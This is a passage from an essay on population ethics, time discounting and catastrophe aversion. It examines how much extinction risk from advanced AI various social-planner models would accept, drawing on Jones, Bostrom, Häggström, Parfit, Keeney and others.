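The same trade exists inside the AI model. With ρ at 2 per cent, a stable population with infinite consumption is worth 350 per person alive today. A population that grows at 1.9 per cent a year, in which everyone has a flow utility of only 0.36, is worth 0.36/0.001, or 360. On Jones's γ = 2 curve, 0.36 corresponds to about 15 per cent of what the average American consumes now, or $6,000 a year. The planner prefers this crowded, poor world to a world of unlimited wealth. (The curve deserves some suspicion at this end. It puts the point at which life stops being worth living at one-seventh of average American consumption, around $5,700, and many people who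 live on less would disagree.)

There are three common ways out, and each has its own cost.

Average utilitarianism avoids the conclusion because the crowded world has the lower average. But suppose ten people have a welfare of 10 each. Adding one person in torment, at −10, lowers the average to 8.2. Adding ten people with decent lives, at 5 each, lowers it to 7.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to create the one tormented person than the ten people with decent lives.

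Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed threshold from the welfare of each life before adding it to the total. If the threshold is 5, a life at 1 counts as −4, so a trillion such lives make the world far worse. But a life at 3 is worth living, and it counts as −2. Ten such lives count as −20, while one life at −10 counts as −15, so the planner again prefers to create the miserable person. The threshold also has little effect on the AI gamble. Subtracting 3 from the flow utility of everyone not yet born (half of what the average American has) lowers the total utilitarian's cutoff only from 29 to 27 per cent.

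On person-affecting views, creating a happy person does not make an outcome better, since nobody would have been worse off if that person had never existed. On the simplest version, only people who already exist count. This implies that a drug that made everyone slightly happier and permanently infertile would be an improvement, and that nuclear waste that poisons people in 300 years would not matter. One revision is to count everyone who will exist whichever option the planner chooses. But who is born depends on who meets whom and when, and a change as large as advanced AI would soon alter nearly every conception. After a generation or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other options, so the revised view has nearly the same implications as the simple one. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

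A short proof shows why nobody has found a painless escape. Compare three worlds:

| World | Who lives and how well | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 101, plus 990 people at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| B | the same 1,000 people as in A+, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ looks better than A, since everyone in A would be better off and the additional people have lives worth living. B looks better than A+, since it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. If both judgements are right and "better than" is transitive, then B is better than A, which is a small-scale version of the repugnant conclusion.

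The average view ranks A+ below A, and so does a critical-level view with the level set at 5. A planner who counts only the ten people in A prefers A+ to A but rejects B, where those ten lose almost everything. Once the other 990 exist, the same planner counts them too and chooses B. This rule is awkward to use for a choice that binds every later generation, because its ranking depends on when the decision is made.

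Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that reach similar impossibility results from weaker assumptions. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the difficulty confronts any moral theory that gives welfare some weight, not just total utilitarianism. Budolfson and Spears (2022) also point to formal proofs, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, that one can't avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up something else.

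*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 authors, holds that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate. Some of the 29 accept the conclusion as true, while others distrust intuitions about populations too large to imagine. If the statement is right, total utilitarianism can't be refuted just by showing that it implies the repugnant conclusion, but the statement doesn't endorse the theory.

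Experiments on ordinary people's intuitions don't favour any one of these theories. *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports nine such experiments. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which counts against the view that creating people is neutral. They cared about both total and average happiness. Because they cared about the average, they even approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than those already there. When prompted to reflect, they leaned more towards the total. They also wanted more happy people than unhappy ones before they would call a population good on balance, whereas in a simple sum equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out.

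The dispute over the repugnant conclusion matters less for AI than its fame suggests. Parfit's comparison holds other things equal, and nobody in it has to die so that the larger population can exist. harsimony's planner risks the lives of 8 billion actual people to create others. Someone could agree that the crowded world is better than the small rich one and still deny that anyone may risk killing the people in the small one to create the crowded one. The joint statement therefore does little to support a planner who accepts a 90 per cent risk for a tenfold population.

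### Counting only people alive today

Leaving future people out is the obvious response, and Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that it can make the planner less cautious. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

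(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. A much smaller medical gain still justifies a large risk by this standard. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent, and 67 per cent if life were also twice as good.

The 97 per cent figure assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. At the 3 per cent discount rate that Bostrom calls medium, 40 more years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The limit then falls to 44 per cent, which is still high but less than half the original figure.

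Most of the paper asks when to launch. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but each year about one person in forty dies before the launch. In the basic timing model, without discounting, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 5 per cent of its current level each year, the formula gives 32 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes about nine years. With progress of only 1 per cent a year the threshold rises to 69 per cent, so this planner would launch at once at a 50 per cent risk, because waiting buys too little safety. Rapid progress of 20 per cent a year brings the threshold down to about 10 per cent.

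Bostrom then adds discounting, which usually lengthens the wait but can shorten it when life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. He also lets each additional year be worth less to a person than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. This makes the planner somewhat more careful. Finally, he lets the speed of safety progress vary, because he expects researchers to learn most once they have the actual system to study. In many of those cases, the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

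The paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work, along with digital minds and other matters that Bostrom calls arcane. It also cautions that nobody fully controls the timing, that a badly run pause could backfire, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It nonetheless ends with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a "possible practical upshot."

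The mathematician Olle Häggström is unconvinced by the caveats. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the passage that sets future generations aside a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. He finds the choice of viewpoint especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work, including a 2003 paper on the cost of delaying technology, gave enormous weight to people in the far future. The complaint that Bostrom disguises his viewpoint is a little unfair, since the subtitle of the paper Häggström criticizes is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People" and both the abstract and the conclusions name the person-affecting viewpoint.

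Häggström's objection about preferences is more fundamental, because it applies even if only existing people count. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but many people also want humanity to continue after them, and a planner who ignores that wish isn't serving them well. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, and suggests that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren and young people's wish to save their grandparents roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this covers only concern for people alive today. A defender of Bostrom's approach could reply that people are confused about what they want and would choose the longer life on reflection, but Häggström rejects this as paternalism. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper.

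Even a modest concern for later generations can delay the best launch date a lot. In the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its level each year, the best date for existing people is about nine years away. Launching then gives them about 774 more years of life on average, at a 32 per cent risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16 per cent.

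A planner in 1800 who faced the same offer and counted only the living would have accepted a high chance of human extinction for a small chance of very long lives. The people who now apply the rule would then probably never have existed. Defenders of the view have to accept this implication, but it doesn't refute the view, since they deny that unborn people lose anything.

Bostrom doesn't establish that people alive today would want the gamble, because the model leaves out how much they care about what comes after them.

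### Digital minds

harsimony's remark about ems and AI systems points to the largest group of potential extra people. Human populations grow slowly, since children take decades to raise. Software needs only a copy and a computer to run it. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss the consequences in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If digital minds can have welfare, they could multiply as fast as hardware allows, live on very little, run faster than human brains, and perhaps enjoy things more intensely than people can. Shulman and Bostrom argue that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that a naive way of respecting them could be disastrous for humanity.

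A total utilitarian planner has trouble avoiding the naive way of counting people who would exist only because of AI. A population that doubles every year grows at a continuously compounded rate of 69 per cent, far above any discount rate that economists use, so total discounted welfare has no finite value if the growth never stops. If the population has a ceiling, the 1 − 1/K rule applies. Under that rule, a thousand digital minds for every human, each with a life as good as a human's, would justify a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction.

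Doubt about whether software can feel anything lowers the cutoff for extinction risk less than one might hope. If the planner puts the chance at only 1 per cent, the thousand minds per human still add ten human-sized shares to the expected sum. With the human share, that makes eleven, and the cutoff is 91 per cent. But digital minds might also suffer. If their lives were bad on balance, enough of them would make the sum negative, and the planner would refuse AI even at zero risk of extinction.

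A planner who maximizes average welfare can also accept a high risk for the sake of new minds, even though population size as such doesn't matter on this view. Suppose nine out of ten minds were digital and each had ten times the welfare of today's average American, 60 a year instead of 6. Average welfare would rise from 6 to 54.6, and the planner would accept an 89 per cent risk. Only a planner who counts only people alive today gives the new minds no weight, and that planner has to give them some as soon as they exist.

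Counting digital minds also changes the value of the bad outcome. Jones gives extinction a value of zero because everyone is dead. If AI systems killed all humans and went on to live good lives, a total utilitarian who counted them would give that outcome a value above zero. If their total welfare exceeded that of humanity's future without AI, this planner would prefer developing AI even if human extinction were certain. The risk cutoff would then put no limit on the danger to humans. It limits that danger in Jones's model only because he counts human welfare alone.

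## How much should the distant future count?

The planner gives people's welfare less weight the later it comes, whichever people it counts. Jones's main case implies a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year if the birth rate is 1 per cent. With a 2 per cent time preference, one death today matters as much as 22,000 deaths five centuries from now. Lowering the time preference can make the planner much more cautious about AI or much more willing to gamble, depending on whether AI would make the population grow and whether the planner can wait.

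### Why discount welfare at all?

Sidgwick and Ramsey thought that we shouldn't care less about people just because they live later. An illness in the year 2526 will be as bad for the patient as the same illness today. Later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, but the curvature of flow utility already accounts for that.

The economist Kenneth Arrow worried about how much an impartial planner would ask of people alive now, and Ramsey's theory of saving illustrates the problem. Without discounting, saving multiplied by the welfare from an extra unit of consumption should equal the gap between today's flow utility and its ceiling. On the γ = 2 curve, the gap is 1/c and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c², so saving should equal consumption, c. People should therefore save half their income every year, whatever the return. Ramsey admitted that this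 was far more than anyone would normally suggest. In an economy whose only income is a 5 per cent return on capital, a pure time preference of 2 per cent lowers the share to 30 per cent. In "Discounting, Morality, and Gaming" (1999), Arrow argued that no generation has a duty to give up so much for its successors.

The argument that a generation may favour itself is about duties, and it doesn't show that later welfare is worth less. Someone can spend money on a holiday instead of giving it to strangers without believing that the strangers' suffering matters less than their own. A constant discount rate also requires a generation to care less about people in 400 years than about people in 300, and a right to favour itself gives it no reason to do that.

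Tjalling Koopmans offered a more technical reason in 1960. He set out conditions for ranking endless streams of consumption, including that if two streams are identical in their first year, removing that year should not change which is better. He proved that a numerical ranking that meets his conditions must show some impatience, though even a minuscule discount rate satisfies them. Koopmans himself still preferred on ethical grounds to treat generations alike.

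Sidgwick could have accepted another reason for discounting the future, which is that it may never happen. Houlden points out that a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as a 1 per cent discount rate, because a unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units in expectation. But the available estimates of these risks are small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes pose an extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. For man-made risks they use about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure often quoted from Nicholas Stern's work on climate change. A background risk of 2 per cent a year would mean an 86 per cent chance of extinction within a century even without AI. So most of the discount in Jones's main case must rest on pure time preference, which Sidgwick and Ramsey rejected.

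### A more patient planner

Jones tests what happens when the planner gives more weight to the future, as longtermists recommend. He returns to the case where AI delivers infinite consumption, but this time he lowers pure time preference minus the birth rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. With a birth rate of 1 per cent, pure time preference is then 0.55 per cent.

At γ = 2, the future without AI is now worth

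7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255 = 1,273 − 39 = 1,234.

If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the future with AI is worth 1,273, and the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. In that case, AI only brings people close to the ceiling sooner than ordinary growth would. That head start becomes a smaller part of the total as the planner looks further ahead, so the cutoff falls towards zero.

Halving mortality reverses the result. The effective discount rate with AI falls to 0.05 per cent, the future is worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000, and the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent. In the table below, Jones calculates the cutoffs for rates of 2 and 0.55 per cent, and the others follow from his formula.

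| Pure time preference (birth rate 1%) | Cutoff, same mortality | Cutoff, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 0.75% | 3.9% | 68.0% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.51% | 2.9% | 98.1% |

The last column rises because the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year with AI, and the sum becomes infinite once pure time preference falls to that rate. At a pure time preference of 0.55 per cent, half the value of the future with AI comes after the year 3400, when there would be about a thousand times as many people as now. If the birth rate fell along with the death rate, the cutoff would be 3.1 per cent instead of 91 per cent. The cutoff would also be 3.1 per cent for a planner who maximised average welfare at each moment, and about 36 per cent for one who counted only people alive today.

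In Jones's example with no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Undiscounted sums usually run into a problem, because total welfare is infinite with or without the longer lives if humanity never ends. Jones avoids this by comparing the welfare of a typical year in each future.

### Now, later or never

All these cutoffs are based on a choice between starting AI now and never having it. A planner who would accept a 91 per cent risk rather than do without AI forever may still be in no hurry to start.

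Suppose the patient planner above has an AI that halves mortality and carries a 90 per cent risk. Launching now is worth a tenth of 14,000, or 1,400. Waiting a year reduces that by 0.55 per cent, or 7.7, but everyone gets an ordinary year first, worth about 6. The net loss is only about 1.7, and lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 140. So the planner would wait if the year brought the risk down from 90 to 89.98 per cent.

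The less patient planner in Jones's main case would also wait for a modest gain in safety. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption, leaves mortality unchanged and carries a 5 per cent risk. The planner would accept that risk if the alternative were never having AI, but would wait a year if that cut the risk below about 4.8 per cent.

Bostrom made the comparison between now and later on a much larger scale two decades before these models. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that advanced technology could support a vast population across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of good lives. A utilitarian might conclude that speed is everything. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years uses up only 1 per cent of a billion-year future. Cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth about as much.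 Bostrom therefore tells standard utilitarians to maximise safety, not speed. (He reaches a less patient conclusion in his 2026 paper, where only existing people count and many of them die during the wait.)

Ten million years is too long a delay once other dangers are counted. If natural disasters ended humanity at a rate of one in 870,000 a year, a delay of about 8,700 years would lose 1 per cent of the expected future. With a man-made risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the limit drops to ten years, whether or not AI would remove the danger. If it would, each year of delay adds another 0.1 per cent chance of dying before the protection arrives. If it wouldn't, humanity can expect only about a thousand more years, so each year of delay loses a thousandth of the total. A utilitarian would still accept a delay of up to ten years for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, but would have a reason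 to care how long a pause lasts.

### Models in which the planner can wait

Houlden's extension of Jones's simpler model found that a six-month pause usually does more harm than good. It also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, assuming that the yearly risk from AI shrinks by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of pausing. In two of the cases Houlden originally reported, the best pauses last five and thirteen years and reduce the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 and 0.27 per cent. In many others, he reported that the planner should not pause at all. In August 2025, he added a correction because his code had settled on the best choice among nearby options and missed better ones further away. The new code finds worthwhile pauses in additional cases. The original table therefore understates the case for pausing and is not reliable evidence that a planner with high curvature would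 refuse to wait.

Houlden's planner knows how fast waiting reduces the danger, but the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study a planner who waits to find out whether there is a danger at all. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may be harmful. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. A planner who starts with a 50 per cent belief that a disaster is coming, and expects it to arrive at a rate of 10 per cent a year if so, will lower that belief to 27 per cent after ten years without a disaster and 12 per cent after twenty.

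The planner adopts the technology first in sectors where a disaster would do little damage. Measure the damage as a multiple of what the technology produces in the sector. If all sectors are equally suited to the technology, the highest damage the planner will risk is

L = 1 + (ρ − g₁) · [(1 − 1/Q)/h − (1/Q)/(ρ − g₀)].

Here ρ is the discount rate, g₁ and g₀ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, Q is how many times better the new one is now, and h is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. With ρ = 5 per cent, g₀ = 2 per cent, Q = 1.25 and h = 0.5 per cent, L is 1.27 if the new technology grows at 3 per cent a year, but only 1.13 if it grows at 4 per cent. The planner therefore adopts the faster-growing technology in fewer sectors, even though it is more promising. Faster growth makes a future disaster more damaging and a short delay less important,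 because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Greater patience has the same effect in this formula. With the new technology growing at 3 per cent, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 4.5 per cent reduces L from 1.27 to 1.12. In Jones's model with halved mortality, a lower discount rate made the planner accept more risk, but here it makes the planner adopt more slowly, because the planner can wait without giving the technology up.

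The model suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction. Adopting AI in schools before power stations limits the damage from a bad chatbot, but an AI capable of killing everyone could do so from any sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a disaster becomes apparent at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology, so the planner can learn by waiting at little risk. If people discover the dangers mainly by using AI, the planner learns less by waiting.

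Trammell and Aschenbrenner challenge the assumption that going slower is safer. They distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction before it reaches safety. If this takes 200 years, the overall risk is 18 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 100 years and the risk falls to 9.5 per cent. Stopping progress during this stage would be the worst choice, because a constant yearly risk would eventually lead to extinction.

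Their argument relies on rising incomes to make humanity safer in the long run. Richer people put a higher value on survival, so a sensible planner spends a growing share of income on safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, but it falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

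The gain is small next to the AI risks in this debate. Delaying all technology by ten years would lose roughly as much as the jump gains, so a ten-year pause would still improve the odds of survival if it lowered the extinction risk from AI by a little over one percentage point. A pause on AI alone would also let vaccines and other protective technologies advance, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up all technology at once. They note that in Jones's models the danger comes from taking the step, so its timing doesn't change the total risk. They also warn that bad policy could overturn their result, and that the result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

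What a pause achieves therefore depends on how people use the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building stronger models. Going slower prolongs the danger from models already running and does not by itself reduce the danger of each advance, so delay helps only if the lab uses it for productive safety research. In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of irreversible loss of control. If the lab instead puts all its computing power into safety at first and then follows the same full-speed path, it reaches each milestone at most 12 months later. The risk falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

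Gan doesn't convert the risk into welfare. Every planner in this section would accept the delay in his scenario because it lowers the risk by 67 percentage points, and in the examples above a reduction of less than one point was enough to justify a one-year delay. But the scenario uses the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

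### The Paradox of Doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a model in which individuals die at a yearly rate m and humanity goes extinct at a yearly rate M. A selfish person discounts the future for both risks, because either would end their life. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare discounts only for M if the population is stable, because births replace the people who die. The planner gives next year's welfare a weight of 1 − M, the following year's (1 − M)², and so on. This has the awkward consequence that the more likely extinction is, the less the planner values the future.

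People who come to believe that M is higher should therefore care less about the future, including about preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They make one exception for cases where people believe a particular measure would lower M.

The exception is broad. With a stable population, constant welfare and no other discounting, humanity can expect 1/M more years. The table compares two safety measures. One averts a separate, one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent and leaves M unchanged. The other permanently lowers M to 0.1 per cent.

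| Yearly extinction risk (M) | Expected future | Gain from averting a one-time 1% risk | Gain from lowering M to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | 900 years |
| 2% | 50 years | 0.5 years | 950 years |

The paradox holds for the one-time measure, because saving humanity from a single danger extends its future only a little if humanity is probably doomed anyway. But the measure that gives humanity lasting safety becomes more valuable as the danger grows. So someone who thinks AI is one of many threats that will keep coming has less reason to spend on AI safety than someone who thinks the present danger will pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's prediction of falling risk matters to longtermists for the same reason.

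The paradox is a weak explanation of why people actually neglect the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discount the future by an average of 33 per cent a year. Adding another percentage point for extinction would hardly change their behaviour. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that people dismiss dangers which have never materialised, which seems more plausible and doesn't require a change in discount rates.

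### Tiny probabilities and endless sums

The stakes are enormous for a planner who doesn't discount future lives. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives a century, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, so the planner would let 9,000 people die today to achieve it. Many people take this as proof that the argument contains a mistake.

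Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" that the alternatives have problems too. Their example starts with a good future that is certain. Exchanging it for a 99 per cent chance of one ten times as good looks like an excellent trade. Each further trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance by 0.99, so after a thousand trades the chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000. Someone who accepts every trade and the final result is reckless, while someone who refuses at some point is timid, because they turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to approve of each trade but not of the whole series, which means giving up transitivity.

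Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022). One of his arguments concerns theories that limit how much total value can count. If the total includes past lives, how close the world is to the limit depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A planner might then have to study ancient Egypt before deciding about AI, even though its decision can't affect the people who lived then.

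At γ = 2, with a stable population and Jones's main discount rate, the future can't be worth more than 350 per person. His planner is therefore timid, in the sense that no prize, however large, could justify a risk above 7.1 per cent. This limit depends on discounting as well as on the curvature of flow utility, because curvature caps what one person can enjoy in a year but not the number of people or years.

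The objection does little to weaken Bostrom's argument for delay, because a percentage point is not a tiny probability, and neither are the 5 and 10 per cent estimates in surveys of AI researchers. The objection matters more for someone deciding whether to donate to a project that might lower the risk by one part in a trillion, because that calculation depends entirely on multiplying a guess by an enormous number.

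If welfare stays positive forever and the planner doesn't discount it, total welfare is infinite with or without AI. Even a 1 per cent chance of infinite welfare has infinite expected value, so the planner ranks a launch that almost certainly kills everyone equal to one that is almost certainly safe. Jones's cutoff formula becomes 1 − ∞/∞, which is undefined.

Ramsey avoided this problem in some cases by adding up how far each year falls short of the ceiling. On the γ = 2 curve, a stable population without AI has shortfalls that shrink by 2 per cent a year and add up to 50, while infinite consumption has no shortfall. Extinction falls short by 7 every year forever, so its total shortfall is infinite and the planner accepts no risk of extinction. This agrees with the limit Jones finds for unchanged mortality.

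The method fails when there is no ceiling to approach. A common substitute is to compare running totals and choose the future that eventually stays ahead, but sometimes neither future does. Suppose one future has a welfare of 2 every year and another has 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Their running totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 3, 7, 7, and the lead changes every year forever. More generally, the economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking of all endless streams can treat generations equally, count every gain to any generation as an improvement, and also avoid sudden reversals when welfare levels change slightly.

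Allowing for extinction makes the sum finite again without any pure time preference, as long as the yearly extinction risk is higher than the rate of population growth. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year is enough if the population is stable, but not if AI halves mortality, as in Jones's scenario, because the population then grows by 0.5 per cent a year. In that case, a planner who doesn't discount the future would again accept any risk short of certain extinction.

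## Is a chance that everyone dies as bad as the same expected number of deaths?

Jones's planner considers a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Either way, each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying. Jones points out that many people instinctively feel these risks aren't equal, and that acting on this instinct could lead to lower cutoffs than his.

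The equality holds because births in the model are proportional to the number of people alive. Population at date t is N₀ · e^(nt), where n is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a disaster kills 10 per cent of people today, there will be 10 per cent fewer parents and then 10 per cent fewer children, so the population will stay 10 per cent below its old path forever. The planner's sum therefore falls by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected sum by the same amount.

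### When the population recovers

Real populations can recover, as Europe's did after the Black Death, though that took well over a century. Suppose that a population that would otherwise be stable regains 2 per cent of its remaining shortfall each year, and that each person's welfare stays the same throughout. For a total utilitarian, killing 10 per cent of people then reduces the value of the future by only 5 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent, and by about 0.5 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the expected value of the future by 10 per cent at either rate.

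A total utilitarian planner considers a chance that everyone dies worse than the same expected number of deaths with survivors, because if some people survive, new people can later make up for the dead. A planner who counts only people alive today gives no credit for replacements and therefore treats the two risks as equal.

Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Suppose the survivors of the smaller war multiply at 2 per cent a year, so that they need 230 years to return to today's numbers:

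| Discount rate | Share of the future's value lost if 99% die | Further loss if the last 1% die too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, with recovery | 16% | 84% |
| 2%, with recovery | 94% | 6% |
| Any rate, without recovery | 99% | 1% |

A total utilitarian who barely discounts the future agrees with Parfit. Adding recovery to Jones's model would not be enough to make his planner agree, because at a 2 per cent discount rate most of what the survivors' descendants enjoy comes too late to matter much.

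Parfit expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent instead of 99, to make recovery more believable. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, 80 per cent dying and 100 per cent dying. Those who gave the expected ranking then said which step was worse, from nobody to 80 per cent or from 80 to 100. The table gives the share who chose the step to extinction:

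| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, and survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

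In the American sample, the increase for infertility was not statistically significant. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86 per cent chose the step to extinction without being told anything about the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think about the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, but caution that the answers may not reflect people's considered views.

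Participants would have to think extinction much worse than its death toll alone to agree with Parfit, because going from 80 per cent dying to extinction kills only a quarter as many people as going from no deaths to 80 per cent. Someone might score 80 per cent dying as a loss of 80 and extinction as a loss of 150. They would think the first step worse (80 against 70), but would still rate a 10 per cent chance of extinction (15) worse than 10 per cent of people dying for certain (10). So a participant could disagree with Parfit and still share the instinct that Jones describes.

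### Judging prospects or outcomes

A planner can judge a risk ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, or ex post, by the possible outcomes. Suppose ten people face one of four risks, each with one expected death:

| Risk | Each person's chance of dying | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 100% for one, 0% for nine | always 1 |
| A lottery picks one person to die | 10% | always 1 |
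| Everyone faces a separate risk | 10% | 0 (35%), 1 (39%), 2 or more (26%) |
| Everyone shares one risk | 10% | 0 (90%), 10 (10%) |

A utilitarian is indifferent between all four risks if nobody outside the group is affected and every life has the same value. The sum of people's expected welfare equals the expected value of total welfare, so it doesn't matter who dies or how correlated the deaths are. Someone who cares about fair chances will object to the first risk, and someone who fears a massacre will object to the last.

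Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, call these two concerns risk equity and catastrophe aversion. Risk equity is a preference for equalising people's chances of dying, and catastrophe aversion is a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the two conflict.

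If one of two people has a 20 per cent risk of dying and the other has none, there is an 80 per cent chance of no deaths and a 20 per cent chance of one. If each has an independent 10 per cent risk, the chances are 81 per cent for no deaths, 18 per cent for one and 1 per cent for two. Making the risks equal therefore replaces a 2 per cent chance of one death with a 1 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of two. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths and still prefers equal risks must prefer a coin flip between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. The same planner will also prefer correlated deaths to independent ones, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction to the certain death of 10 per cent of people.

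Keeney's proof requires the risks to be independent. Without independence, a lottery can give everyone the same chance of dying and still kill exactly one person, which satisfies both the concern for equal risk and the concern to avoid catastrophe. Bernard and colleagues also show that the relationship between the risks matters, using two people whose risks of dying are 50 and 25 per cent. Equalising both at 37.5 per cent makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic if the two always die together and less catastrophic if they never do. A planner who counts only deaths can't use the lottery to satisfy both concerns, because such a planner considers it exactly as bad as the certain death of a named person.

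Planners often don't know how correlated the risks are. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, give the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough money to protect two of them fully. If the planner protects two, exactly one building collapses. If the planner spreads the money evenly, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapsing, and the planner no longer knows whether one will collapse or all three might collapse together. In Keeney's setting with unknown correlation, they prove that a more equal allocation always makes the total more uncertain.

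In *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989), Fishburn and Straffin work out which principles for comparing distributions of deaths a planner can hold without contradiction. Knowing this doesn't determine which principles to give up. Risk equity doesn't help with AI either, because everyone faces the same risk from extinction.

Concern for equality of outcomes makes the planner less cautious about extinction from AI. In "Assessing Risky Social Situations" (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey defends a rule that converts each possible outcome into the equal level of welfare that would be just as good, then takes the expected value. Suppose living people have a welfare of 6, the dead have 0, and the planner finds the equal level by averaging square roots and squaring the result. If 10 per cent of people are certain to die, the equal level is (0.9 × √6)², or 4.86. A 10 per cent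 chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. The planner prefers the chance of extinction because everyone has the same welfare whether or not it happens.

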